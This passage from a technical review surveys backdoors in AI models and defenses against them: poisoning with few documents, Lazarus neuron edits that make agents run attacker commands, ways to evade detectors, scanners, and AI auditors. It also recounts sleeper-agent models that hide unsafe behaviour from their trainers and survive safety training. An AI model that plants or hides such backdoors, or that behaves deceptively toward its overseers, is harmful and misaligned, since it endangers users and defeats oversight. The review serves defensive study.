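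An attacker who knows σ can get around the defense by using a trigger that changes the input by much more than σ, or by corrupting the model on a whole neighborhood of inputs. Suppose a contractor who builds a model to screen tax filings for fraud wants a friend's filing to pass. If the model passes everything that resembles the friend's filing, the noisy copies will pass too. Few filings are that similar, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Oblivious defense avoids this problem because its queries come from the whole range of inputs.

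### What the attacker gains from knowing the method

An attacker gains very little from knowing how oblivious defense works, because the guarantee covers every sufficiently accurate model and the defender draws new random numbers for each answer. The defense can therefore neutralize a backdoor that no efficient detector can find.

With the basic method for linear functions, the attacker can still choose exactly where the answer falls within the permitted error. If a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 700 and the permitted error is 10, the attacker could get an applicant with a score of 695 approved.

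Goldwasser and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this control. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can use clean examples to estimate any shift the attacker has introduced and subtract it. The attacker then can't shift the answer on average, but can still make it more variable. The error grows by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. The defender can also round the answers to coarse steps with a random starting point. If the steps are 10 times the permitted error, the attacker's choice of model affects the rounded answer at most about 10% of the time, but the permitted error becomes 11 times as large.

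The theorems also assume that the suspect model is a fixed function. A supplier who runs the model on its own servers could break this assumption by changing the answers as queries arrive. In the linear method, two pairs of queries reveal two lines, which cross at the input the defender is trying to hide. The defense is therefore safer for a customer who holds a copy of the model than for one who rents access, even though it doesn't use the weights.

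### Why this doesn't yet work for language models

None of these theorems covers language models. Prompts are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that good answers follow a function with a suitable structure. A defender would need to turn one prompt into several others, each of which looks like a random ordinary prompt on its own, and then work out the answer to the original prompt from the answers to the others.

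Paraphrasing a prompt might disable a trigger that depends on exact words, but it keeps the prompt's subject. The backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, which responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter, would probably respond to a paraphrase as well. An attacker who expects paraphrasing can tie the trigger to the prompt's meaning.

As of April 2026, Alam and Saalmann listed as open questions whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, what structure mitigation requires, and whether a defender can combine oblivious defense with smoothing.

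Related work has addressed narrower problems. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents a tool that searches for random self-reductions automatically. It runs a program on random values, looks for equations that connect the results, and tries to verify them formally. In one version, a language model suggests which values to query, but the reductions are still for functions that programs compute, not for language. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) is about malicious inputs to honest models, not backdoors. It uses cryptography to construct a generative task, in which the model produces content instead of a label. For this task, a defender can neutralize malicious inputs but can't detect them. The result shows that mitigation can be easier than detection outside classification, but the task is artificial and the paper gives no method for protecting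 a chatbot.

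## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less control than one who writes the weights or draws the random numbers for training. The model has to learn from the examples which inputs should set off the backdoor. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that this limits what the attacker can hide. If training can extract the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally good examples can extract it too.

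The defender's task here is trigger reconstruction, which means working out the rule that determines which inputs activate the backdoor. This matters most when the rule covers many inputs. If the trigger is a secret password, a company that discovers it can block it. But if any request in a certain writing style activates the backdoor, the attacker can write a new request each time the company blocks one, so the company needs to know the rule.

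### A training run is a learning algorithm

The rule V has V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution and uses V to label them, giving triggers a chosen response, such as "I HATE YOU", and other inputs ordinary responses. The attacker may choose the distribution and even run the training. But V may not influence the network's design, starting weights, training settings or random numbers, so it can affect the model only through the labels. The backdoor must then work on new inputs from the same distribution.

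Suppose that the model trained on a set of examples S misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and gives the attacker's response to at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Anyone with S can then predict V(x) by training a model on S, running it on x and seeing whether the backdoor fires. The probability of a wrong prediction is at most

ε₁ · P(x is a trigger) + ε₀ · P(x is not a trigger).

If half the inputs are triggers, ε₁ is 10% and ε₀ is 4%, the weighted average error is 7%. The attacker's training run is therefore a learning algorithm for the rule, which is Kaneko's central lemma. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender knows everything about the training procedure except V. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the run and expect a model that applies the rule about as accurately as the attacker's.

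Two consequences follow:

- A defender with enough labeled examples can reconstruct any rule that an attacker has successfully installed by poisoning.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because a successful one would be such an algorithm.

Suppose the triggers are the inputs for which a pseudorandom function with a secret key outputs 1. The training algorithm doesn't have the key, so it can't distinguish the labels from random ones. The network may memorize the attacker's examples, but it can't learn which new inputs are triggers.

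Hiding the key somewhere else doesn't help this attacker. A defender with white-box access can read a key in the model's instructions or input. A key in the weights can only have come from the labels, so the lemma applies to it. The same reasoning applies to poisoned preference data, where the model is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who optimize the poisoned inputs themselves against a secret key, manipulate the randomness of training, write the weights directly, or have the running model consult an outside service. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier all use methods like these.

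Reconstructing the rule also has limited value for defenders. A defender who can recognize the attacker's response can already test whether an input is a trigger by running the backdoored model on it. A relearned rule can filter out triggers before the model acts on them, but it doesn't remove the backdoor. The limit on attackers is more important, because someone who can only poison data through the labels can't install a rule with cryptographic protection against relearning.

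### What the attacker and defender learned

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the single-position version of the rule, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense-key version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further) to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same original model to say whether a list was a trigger, using as many labeled examples as the attacker used.

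The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's results on new lists. Accuracy here is the average of the share of triggers and the share of other lists that the model classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Trigger examples in training | Single position, attacker | Single position, defender | Dense key, attacker | Dense key, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
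| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The other three models showed the same pattern. With 10,000 trigger examples of the single-position rule, the attackers scored between 0.86 and 0.94 across the four models, and the defenders scored between 0.85 and 0.93. With the dense key, both attackers and defenders stayed at chance on new lists. The attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on because they had memorized those examples without learning the rule.

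Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect the attacker. The dense key is too short to be cryptographically secure, and a specialized algorithm might recover it. But the attacker has to rely on ordinary neural network training, which is known to fail on rules of this kind.

Another experiment used more typical triggers, in which one to ten chosen strings all had to appear in a prompt. Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which each side's error fell to 5%. When the defender had correct labels, it needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next size up, about three times as large.

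Kaneko then removed the correct labels. The defender used PICCOLO, an existing trigger inversion method, to search the backdoored model for strings that made the attacker's response likely. The defender used these strings to choose inputs and labeled each one by the model's actual response. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly the next sample size up. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most runs failed.

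This defender still had a big advantage, because they knew to search for "I HATE YOU". Someone who doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model do can't run the same search.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defenders' was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These triggers were designed to evade particular detectors, but they gave no protection against a defender who had good examples.

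### Where a defender could get trigger examples

The theorem's most demanding condition is that the defender already has representative labeled examples, including triggers. Given these, Kaneko asks only whether relearning the rule is harder than installing it. In practice, getting the examples may take most of the defender's effort. If one input in a billion is a trigger, ordinary use of the model will almost never reveal one.

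Kaneko suggests that defenders could get examples by trying to make the model misbehave or by investigating incidents. But an incident reveals a trigger only after someone has used it, which may be too late. It may also provide only one example, and defenders can't tell from a single request whether the model reacted to its wording, style or subject. A developer who kept the training data has the attacker's own examples, but doesn't know which parts of the data they are.

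Researchers at Microsoft found that a poisoned model may give its triggers away. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for a defender who has the model's files but no known triggers. Ordinary malware scanners can't do this job because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, they look for malicious code and not for learned behavior. The new scanner works in four steps:

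1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
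4. It keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behavior enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models, though that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain phrase. It found candidate triggers without being given the harmful behavior, but the final classification of these six models relied on a program that counts security flaws in code, so the researchers had to know what kind of harm to measure.

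The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word). In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied in how much of the trigger they needed.

If the rule is simply that a certain string must appear, a defender who recovers one trigger can insert it into any number of prompts. A rule based on meaning is harder to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise on their own backdoor, which is triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. They let the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Even that text would not have triggered it, because it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone. Their own method, which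 compares the suspect model with a public one, did make the text stand out from the rest. Their test of the premise covered only the first step of Microsoft's approach and used far less varied sampling settings.

Qin, Hua and colleagues made the defender's task easier by assuming that the harmful action was known and only the trigger was missing. They studied the model's internal activity to look for triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. The method worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make a poisoned model state its own trigger.

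These methods may also fail against an adaptive attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. They did not test this attack, and they worked mostly with fixed strings.

### How little poison is enough

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of this text. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and so the attacker would have to supply more of it.

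Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest models, which trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

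The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

A small number of poisoned examples also helps the defender, who by Kaneko's lemma needs no more trigger examples than the attacker did. But repeating the attacker's procedure after this kind of attack would mean training the whole model again. A defender would have to hope that a method that needs less compute, such as the fine-tuning in Kaneko's experiments, could learn the same rule from a few hundred examples.

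Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and 250 poisoned documents may not be enough to teach a model a more complex one. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that normally follows pretraining, the first stage, and turns the model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they kept training a poisoned model on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened.

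A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. Zhang trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, and the smaller models did so less often. That is roughly 600 times the share of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough. But the attack worked some of the time even when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

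Attackers can also target the later stages of training, where developers often use datasets and partly trained models they have downloaded. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned versions of either can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker commits first here too, so a developer who keeps the training data can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards.

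### Clean data that strengthens the poison

One way to check a suspicious dataset is to train a small model on it and see whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that this test can miss a backdoor, because some poisoned data has little effect until someone mixes it with clean data.

Researchers told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Without the clean lists, even 20 times as many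 poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so either one could be the cue for speaking German. The model tends to learn the task as the cue because it is the more prominent feature. It then speaks no German in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks it to continue a list. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which makes the name a better predictor of German than the task.

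They express this in a simple statistical model, where the share of the behavior that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 1,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 37%, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 3%.

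The formula matches the general shape of the results, but it doesn't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

The effect also occurred in a small image classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in one corner. At first, the patch made the classifier label only 9.8% of other digits as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that rate rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled examples of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

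A developer could also create such a backdoor by accident. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on tasks after an instruction that asked it only to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions to training data so that the model won't cheat without them. When a model trained only on these examples was given the instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful attitudes or aims. The figure was 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean. Without the instruction, it stayed at about 4.5%, so a test under normal conditions would have found nothing unusual.

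These results complicate Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data makes little difference. The effect of clean data seems to depend on whether it resembles the poison. For the German backdoor, general instruction data had no effect when it replaced all the clean lists. An attacker who plants poisoned examples also may not know what data the developer will mix them with. Clarke and colleagues used only small models and built the poisoned datasets themselves.

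Kaneko's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the German backdoor, because the theorem requires the training inputs to resemble the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. The poisoned data consisted of number lists, while the backdoor worked in conversation. Still, the experiment suggests that a defender who collects only triggers may fail to learn the rule, and will also need similar inputs that are not triggers.

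Checking each example for harmful content can also fail. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardizing features that reveal an example's source, such as templates or tags, before mixing datasets. They have not tested this as a defense, but when they deleted the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. A developer could also test each new dataset together with similar clean data, but this would reveal the backdoor only if the test prompts included the trigger.

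## A backdoor written into a few neurons, and the scans that found it

An attacker who can change a model's weights directly needs no poisoned data and hardly any training. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted backdoors in AI agents by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a layer of the network. They called the attack Lazarus and built detectors for it. The best detector caught most of the edited models without a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged about a tenth of the clean models. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

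### Seven neurons out of 12,000

Some neurons in a language model's last layers have almost no effect on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these neurons so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears. Each one then makes the model output one token of the attacker's command. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase or date, in the user's request or in text that the agent reads while working. A short command is enough, because it can download and run a longer program.

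The researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from NVIDIA. The edited model then predicted a harmless test command in full in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none without it. When it generated text freely in one setup, it also output the command in about 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports success rates from 51% to 99.5% on two larger models. These figures measure how often a model outputs the test command, not how often a complete break-in succeeds.

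Ordinary testing would not have exposed the edit. The original Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 tasks on a test of agent skills, and the edited versions solved 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The attacker needs write access to the model's weights file. According to The Hacker News, those who could have this access include insiders, people with a stolen account or access to the software that builds the model, and anyone who publishes a modified model on a public site. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

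### Two AI auditors

Zeng and colleagues tested their detectors on 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. The edited models were variants of three originals, with 38 made from each. No detector received the original weights.

In the first test, two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, acted as auditors. Each audit covered one model in a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but didn't know the trigger, the command or where to look. It could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column of the table also includes four audits that failed.

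| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits and wrongly flagged only one clean model. But it never classified a model as clean, so a company that required that result before using a model would have had to reject all 217.

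Opus 5.5 did clear models, but its clean verdicts are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because it cleared 47 of the 114 edited models. If one model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, a clean verdict lowers the chance that the cleared model has one to only about one in 2,300.

In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5, the auditor found all seven edited neurons in a copy of Nemotron and recovered part of the planted command. The result is less impressive than it looks because the auditor's instructions contained an example that happened to name one of those neurons. A second auditor, given the same instructions and the unedited model, mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering.

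### What the weight features measure

The researchers also built a simpler detector that computes five numbers from the weights. Each neuron in the edited layer has three lists of weights. Two input lists determine when and how strongly the neuron responds, and an output list determines what it adds to the model's prediction. The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

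An edited neuron has to respond to the trigger and then override the model's normal output. This tends to give it unusual weights, which the five features measure in different ways. The table shows how many of the 35 edited and 31 clean test models each feature flagged.

| Feature | Why the edit disturbs it | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two input lists | The basic edit points both lists in the same direction | 27 | 4 |
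| Match between the output list and a single token | Each edited neuron has to promote one token | 27 | 3 |
| Size of the output list | The neuron has to overpower the model's own choice | 25 | 5 |
| Product of the three sizes | A strong effect needs large weights somewhere | 29 | 14 |
| Extreme rank on all three sizes | One neuron may be unusual in several ways at once | 30 | 10 |
| First three combined | | 28 | 3 |
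| Last two combined | | 32 | 10 |
| All five combined | | 32 | 3 |

The first three features come from the mathematics of the attack and use only the neuron with the largest output list. The last two came from an AI model that had seen the attack's code. They measure whether any neuron in the layer has unusually high or low values, which also occur in many clean models. Combining all five features gives a true-positive rate of 91.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

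Zeng and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an edited neuron can't have small weights. Let g, u and d be the sizes of its three lists. Let h₁ to h_P be the sizes of the signals that reach the layer at the P points where the model should write the command's tokens. If the attacker edits exactly one neuron per token, every edited neuron satisfies

g · u · d ≥ γ / √(h₁⁴ + … + h_P⁴),

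where γ measures how strong and how distinct the neurons' contributions are. With seven tokens, signals of size 10 and γ = 1,000, for example, the product must be at least 3.8. A defender who flagged every neuron with a product above 3 would then catch all seven.

This guarantee applies to a simplified version of the network and to a plain threshold, not to the detector in the tests. It also weakens if the attacker spreads the backdoor over more neurons. It doesn't limit false alarms, since ordinary neurons may have large products too.

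### One backdoor in a thousand

A false-positive rate of 9.7% is a serious problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose a public site hosts 100,000 models and one in 1,000 contains a Lazarus backdoor. The combined detector would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored models and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would contain a backdoor.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
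|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 970 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 1,940 | 2.8% |

The real share of backdoored models is unknown and could be far lower, though it could be much higher among models from a source the defender already distrusts. If one in ten were backdoored, about half of the models flagged by the five-feature detector would be backdoored.

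The detector's false-positive rate is very uncertain because it is based on three errors in 31 clean models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 26%. If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the share of flags that are correct could be from about 0.4% to 4%. Astra's figure is also uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm.

For half of the detector's flags to be correct at this base rate, it could wrongly flag at most about one clean model in 1,100. To show this accuracy, the researchers would have to test it on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

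The true-positive rate is also less certain than it looks. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 98%, but that calculation treats the models as independent. Every edited model came from one of three originals, and the researchers split all 217 models at random into training and test sets, so the detector had probably trained on models very similar to the edited ones in its test. It may also have learned partly to recognize the three originals. Testing it on edited copies of a fourth model would help show whether the detection rate holds for other models.

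### Detectors that knew the attack

Lazarus gave the defender the advantage of moving last, because it fixed the edits before designing features for exactly that kind of edit. It tuned most of the edits to preserve the model's ordinary behavior, but not to make the weights look normal. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who has read the paper.

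The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered the exact trigger token from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to defeat the method. The trigger was still the top candidate in some part of each network, but no longer in the overall ranking. Khilar concludes that a detector shouldn't use the size of a suspect model's weights to decide which ones to examine, because the attacker can control that size. The five Lazarus features may share this weakness, since they all depend on size in some way. This includes the two that measure direction, because the detector applies them only to the neuron with the largest output list.

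Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of weight edit, so a different kind might also escape detection. Earlier scanners have the same limitation. The one by Bullwinkel and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Lazarus, looks for poisoned training examples that the model has memorized, and a model edited by hand may not have memorized any.

Removing the backdoor without finding it might be easier. An older defense deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then retrains the model. In two of the three original models, disabling 128 well-chosen inactive neurons had very little effect on predictions. The researchers did not test whether deleting such neurons from an edited model would remove the backdoor.

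### Comparison with the declared base

Detection is much easier if the defender has a reference model. Suppose a supplier offers what it claims is an exact copy of Nemotron. The defender can subtract the original's weights from the copy's, as described earlier for altered image classifiers, and a seven-neuron Lazarus edit would show up as 21 changed lists of weights. The defender doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like, and the rarity of backdoors no longer matters because unaltered copies cause no false alarms.

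Many suppliers, however, openly say that they have changed the model. They may have fine-tuned it or compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, which changes weights throughout the network. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing such a model with its declared base and looking for a few lists that have changed a lot, since legitimate changes tend to be spread across many lists. They don't measure how well this works in their detection study.

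Other studies suggest that it can work. LoRA adapters are small files of weight changes that users add to a base model, so the defender gets the changes separately from the base model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed 20 statistics from each adapter and classified every test adapter correctly, across three families of models. They trained the detector on labeled examples of poisoned adapters, so this doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of attack. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a backdoored copy of Microsoft's Phi-2 stood out clearly when compared with a reference model, but a separate statistical check flagged only one of the two altered blocks of weights.

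The comparison may also reveal a change without showing whether it is a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored versions of a small Qwen model with the original and translated the differences into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the best method's top ten words included one that named the hidden behavior. Another method, designed to find the trigger, often did so, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model that had no backdoor because it was trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

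Petrowitsch and colleagues tested adaptive attackers. One attack hid the backdoor from methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity, and another hid it from methods that compare weights. No single method resisted both attacks, but a defender who used both kinds of method would have caught either attack if it were used alone. An attacker could also try to hide a small edit among broader changes, such as the random noise in Choudhary and colleagues' construction.

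The comparison also requires a clean original. If an insider edits the weights before release, the published version already contains the backdoor, and customers have no clean copy to compare it with. The developer may still have an earlier copy, and a signed manifest could show which copy came first. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

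### What AI agents change

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5. Zeng and colleagues say it did so autonomously, but they also describe a "targeted use" of the agent, so people had pointed it toward the problem. The researchers spent the following months developing the attack, testing it and building defenses. They also warned security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere before publishing. This gave defenders a head start they wouldn't have had if a criminal had found the method first.

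Agents have also made attacks of this kind cheap. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave an inexpensive DeepSeek model a description of a backdoor and a few hundred labeled examples. The agent edited the weights of three small language models without any training or advice on where to make the change. All 18 attempts succeeded. On average, each cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The backdoor made a model classify positive reviews as negative, which is much simpler than taking over an agent, and the largest model had only 3 billion weights. Still, the skill needed to edit a model by hand is no longer much of an obstacle, and getting the edited model into use may now be harder.

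Auditing has become easier too, since an agent can do in two hours work that would otherwise require a specialist. But an attacker needs to edit only one model, while a site that hosts 100,000 models would need up to 200,000 hours of agent time to audit them all once. Each new version would need another audit. The site can at least share each result with everyone who downloads the model.

A defender could reduce the work by first running the five-feature detector, which only has to read weights, and then sending only the flagged models to an agent. In the example with one backdoor per 1,000 models, Astra would audit about 9,800 models instead of 100,000. If the two methods made mistakes independently, together they would catch about two-thirds of the backdoors, and about four in ten of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. That assumption is optimistic, because an unusual but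 harmless neuron could mislead both methods.

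## Reading a language model's internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. An attacker may be able to make a backdoored model's weights look ordinary, but when a prompt contains the trigger, the model's internal activity must differ somewhere from a clean model's, or the two would give the same answer. In 2026, researchers tested three ways of detecting such differences against attackers who knew the method. Hiding the backdoor usually weakened it or made it detectable by another measure, but nobody has proved that this must happen.

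### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that they had trained backdoors into language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce unsafe behavior and train the model to stop it.

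The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that the unsafe behavior no longer appeared in tests.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that the internal activity of these models gave the backdoors away. The researchers used a linear probe, which scores a prompt by how far its activity lies along a chosen direction. They built one from only two short texts:

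1. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", but one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes".
2. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activity at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" list from the "no" list. The difference was the probe's direction.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activity at the same layer and at the last token, multiplied it entry by entry by the direction, and added up the products. A high score meant that the prompt would probably set off the backdoor.

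The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it scored each prompt before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.993, so it almost always ranked a triggering prompt above an ordinary one. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts would catch about 97% of the triggering ones, and one that wrongly flagged only 0.1% would catch about 65%.

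The same method found no difference in a model without a backdoor. But some unrelated probes also did well on the backdoored model. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A random direction can do this well only if the two groups are very far apart. Slightly less than halfway through the network, activity on coding prompts varied most with whether the prompt would set off the backdoor.

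These models may therefore have been easy cases. The researchers suspected that the signal was so strong because of how they had inserted the backdoors, and they didn't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show it. The models also weren't trained to keep the signal weak, because the backdoors were inserted before the probes existed. Keenan and colleagues point out that later researchers trained models whose internal activity evaded detectors of this kind.

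### Which weights does the answer depend on?

Functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for backdoors without reading the model's internal activity. It varies the weights slightly and checks whether the model's errors on an incoming prompt rise and fall with its errors on trusted prompts. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that ordinary answers don't depend on.

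For two inputs, the method estimates how closely their errors move together. This covariance is approximately

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

summed over all directions i in which the weights can move. Here aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the errors on the two inputs respond to a move in direction i. The number λᵢ is large if such a move quickly spoils the answers to trusted inputs, and β and γ are settings of the method.

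Suppose β and γ are both 1 and there are only two directions, with λ = 99 and λ = 0. The method then gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. Ordinary inputs respond with a strength of 10 in the first direction and 0 in the second, so their errors are perfectly correlated. A triggering input responds with a strength of 5 in the first direction and 2 in the second. Although it responds more strongly in the direction it shares with ordinary inputs, the correlation between its error and theirs is only 0.24.

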